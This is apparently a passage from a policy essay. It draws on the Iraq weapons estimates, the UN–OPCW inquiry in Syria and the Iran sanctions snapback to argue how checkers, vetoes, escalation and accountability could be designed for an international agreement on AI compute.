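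In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. German intelligence had interviewed him, but the CIA did not do so itself until 2004.

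The agencies did disagree about some aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and their view prevailed even though the Energy Department, which had the American government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. They found missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed and supervised the destruction of about 70. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA saw no sign of a revived nuclear program and concluded that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets. It also found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

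The inspectors had evidence that the agencies lacked, because they could visit the suspected sites, but they did not declare Iraq innocent. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council on March 7, 2003, that he needed months to settle the remaining questions. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led search that followed found neither weapons stockpiles nor an active nuclear program.

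The additional checkers had improved the evidence, but no rule required the US government to wait for them or accept their conclusions. The inspectors also considered the gaps in Iraq's records unfinished work, while the US government considered them proof of concealment. An AI agreement could set in advance how long a question may stay open and what restrictions apply in the meantime.

### The inquiry that Russia ended

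The Security Council created an inquiry in August 2015 to find out who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The UN ran it jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States both supported it at the time (Sanders-Zakre 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). The inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for others.

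On October 24, 2017, Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the inquiry but left open whether it would reconsider after the next report. Two days later, that report blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed another extension on November 16, and its own proposal for a reformed inquiry got four votes. The next day it vetoed a 30-day extension that 12 of the 15 members supported, and the inquiry's mandate expired at midnight.

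Some of Russia's criticisms had merit. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions* reports that Russia, in its proposal, regretted that investigators had not visited the attack sites and had no complete record of who had handled the evidence. China and Egypt also wanted site visits, which the inquiry had ruled out for security reasons and because too much time had passed. But the 30-day extension would have given the Council time to discuss such reforms. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) reports that Russia insisted that the Council correct the flaws first. Egypt had the better idea of deciding on the inquiry's future separately from the contents of its reports. A fixed term of several years would do this by preventing a government from dismissing the investigators as soon as they accused its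 ally.

The inquiry's supporters then turned to the OPCW's own members, among whom no country has a veto. UN News (2018) reported that until then the OPCW could say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify the attackers in Syria, and SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, counted 26 abstentions. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got 77 percent. If abstentions had counted as votes, it would have got 62 percent and failed. Russia, Iran and Syria voted against it, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* reported that Russia's ambassador questioned the organization's future.

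The new investigation team establishes facts, but the OPCW's member governments decide whether a country has broken the convention. In April 2021, after the team had blamed the Syrian air force for attacks, the governments suspended Syria's voting rights.

In its fifth report, OPCW (2026) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom investigators could name. An earlier OPCW mission had investigated the attack. To get independent opinions, the new team chose experts from different countries and institutions who had never worked on the case, and obtained weather data from separate sources.

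However, the team used the earlier mission's findings as its starting point and examined the same cylinder, which the OPCW had stored since 2017. If someone had planted it, the new experts would have been studying the same fake, so they also tested for signs of staging. The team finished more than nine years after the attack. Syria cooperated only after President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, when the new government gave the team full access to the country.

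### A veto in reverse

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its promises. They therefore designed a procedure, known as the snapback, in which a veto would help the accuser:

1. A party to the deal notifies the Security Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues Iran's relief from sanctions. This takes at least nine votes and no veto, RFE/RL (2025) explained.
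3. If no resolution passes, the old sanctions return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure on August 28, 2025. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) says they accused Iran of holding more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, and of cutting back IAEA monitoring. They had offered to postpone the snapback if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

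Mishra (2025) reports that on September 19 a resolution to continue the relief got four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Nine members opposed it and two abstained. A week later, the Council split the same way over a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, and the sanctions returned on September 28. Under the usual rules, Russia and China could have vetoed new sanctions even if nine members had supported them.

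China, Iran and Russia had already called the snapback "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use it by keeping some of their own sanctions and siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018. They also accused the Europeans of skipping required steps in the deal's dispute procedure. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the Europeans and their supporters still hold that all the earlier sanctions are back in force, while Russia, China and Iran hold that the whole matter expired in October 2025.

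In March 2026, two weeks after the United States went to war with Iran, Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that oversees the sanctions. They lost the vote 11 to 2 (Reuters, 2026). By September the committee still had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The snapback had formally restored the sanctions but not the staff to monitor them. An AI agreement with a similar procedure could name a chair and experts in advance, so that nobody could block their appointment later.

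Another weakness was that the right to use the snapback would expire on October 18, 2025, so the Europeans had to use it before then or lose it. On September 10 the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume cooperation, but the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could confirm that Iran was complying before the snapback's 30 days ran out. If such a right lasted as long as the agreement it enforces, the accusers would not have to choose between acting too early and never acting.

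### Ways out of a deadlock

A majority vote produces a decision, but governments don't vote like independent checkers. The identical splits over Iran suggest that members voted according to their policies and alliances as well as the evidence. Adding more governments to such a vote brings in more interests without making the result much more accurate. The loser may also reject the decision, and a great power can do so with few consequences. For AI, a panel of technical experts could decide the facts by majority vote, and governments could vote separately on the response.

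Reversing the veto prevents an accused country's friends from protecting it. But it also lets one accuser impose a penalty unless the others agree to stop it. This resembles the rule that any one of three checkers may accuse, which produces many false alarms. The Iran deal applied the reversed veto only to Iran, whereas the United States and China would each have to accept being subject to it, and a false accusation could shut down a competitor's data centers. They might accept it for mild measures, such as extra cameras or more frequent checks, which they can withdraw if the accusation proves wrong.

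Under escalation, the first alarm triggers a closer inspection instead of a verdict. In the example with three checkers, suppose any one of them can demand such an inspection, which confirms 95 percent of the real violations sent to it and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false alarms. The two stages together catch 94.2 percent of violations (0.992 × 0.95) and accuse only 0.14 percent of compliant sites, so 87 percent of final accusations are right. Escalation therefore catches more violations than a majority vote and accuses fewer compliant sites. However, it requires a closer inspection at about 15 percent of all sites and gives violations more time to continue. If the closer inspection relied on the same faulty records as the first check, it would repeat the mistake.

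The steps Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings follow this logic. A focused investigation could check more randomly chosen chips or interview more employees. They compare this to the IAEA's practice of remeasuring a plant's entire stock of nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. The expense gives companies a reason to keep clear records. If doubts remain, more people could look at the company's declarations, starting with its own employees and ending with the verifier's experts. A company could also commit many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues would allow partial penalties without complete proof.

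A right to inspect is useless if nobody dares to use it. Baker and colleagues point out that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to a short-notice challenge inspection. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and retaliation whatever they find. Random selection would help, because an inspection would no longer imply an accusation.

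Finally, each government can judge for itself, as under the nuclear test ban, whose monitoring network supplies the same data to everyone. Nobody can then block a verdict, and no government has to accept another's. However, a powerful country can act on a mistaken conclusion, as the United States did in Iraq, while a weak country can do little even if it is right. Two rival governments will probably keep this option whatever else they sign. They can make it safer by agreeing to share their evidence and complete a closer inspection before either retaliates.

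### Who answers for a missed violation

Several checkers may each work less carefully because they expect the others to catch what they miss. Each can also defend a missed violation by pointing out that the others missed it too. If each of three checkers becomes 60 percent likely to catch a violation instead of 80 percent, the chance that at least one catches it falls from 99.2 percent to 93.6. If each becomes only 40 percent likely to catch it, that chance falls to 78.4 percent, slightly lower than for one careful checker working alone.

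An agreement could reduce this problem by making one body responsible for each task at each site, while letting the others check that body's work. At the example data center, the home regulator might be responsible for the chip count and the international agency for the rechecked calculations. The sealed verdicts would show who had raised a concern and who had merely agreed. Governments could also plant some false records, with the company's help, to see which checkers find them. A checker that detects 80 percent of false records should find about 16 of 20 planted ones, and one that detects 40 percent should find about eight.

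The company and its government should also bear responsibility for some missed violations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they can usually detect a violation sooner than a foreign verifier can. A cloud company that reported a customer's forbidden run would show that the customer was to blame. If it stayed silent, it might be complicit. The requirement would work better for large violations than for subtle ones, which an honest cloud company could easily miss.

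The Syrian case shows why checkers should record their doubts. Member governments stated in the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) that Syria could not have declared all its chemical weapons, because it had kept using them. Inspectors found undeclared munitions there in May 2026, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW had not found these weapons earlier, for which the government that hid them is mostly to blame, but it had not declared Syria compliant either.

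Even a careful checker with an 80 percent detection rate misses one violation in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of carelessness. It would be fairer to judge a checker on its record over many cases, including its false alarms. If it could lose its job for missing a violation but faced no penalty for a false accusation, it would have good reason to accuse everyone.
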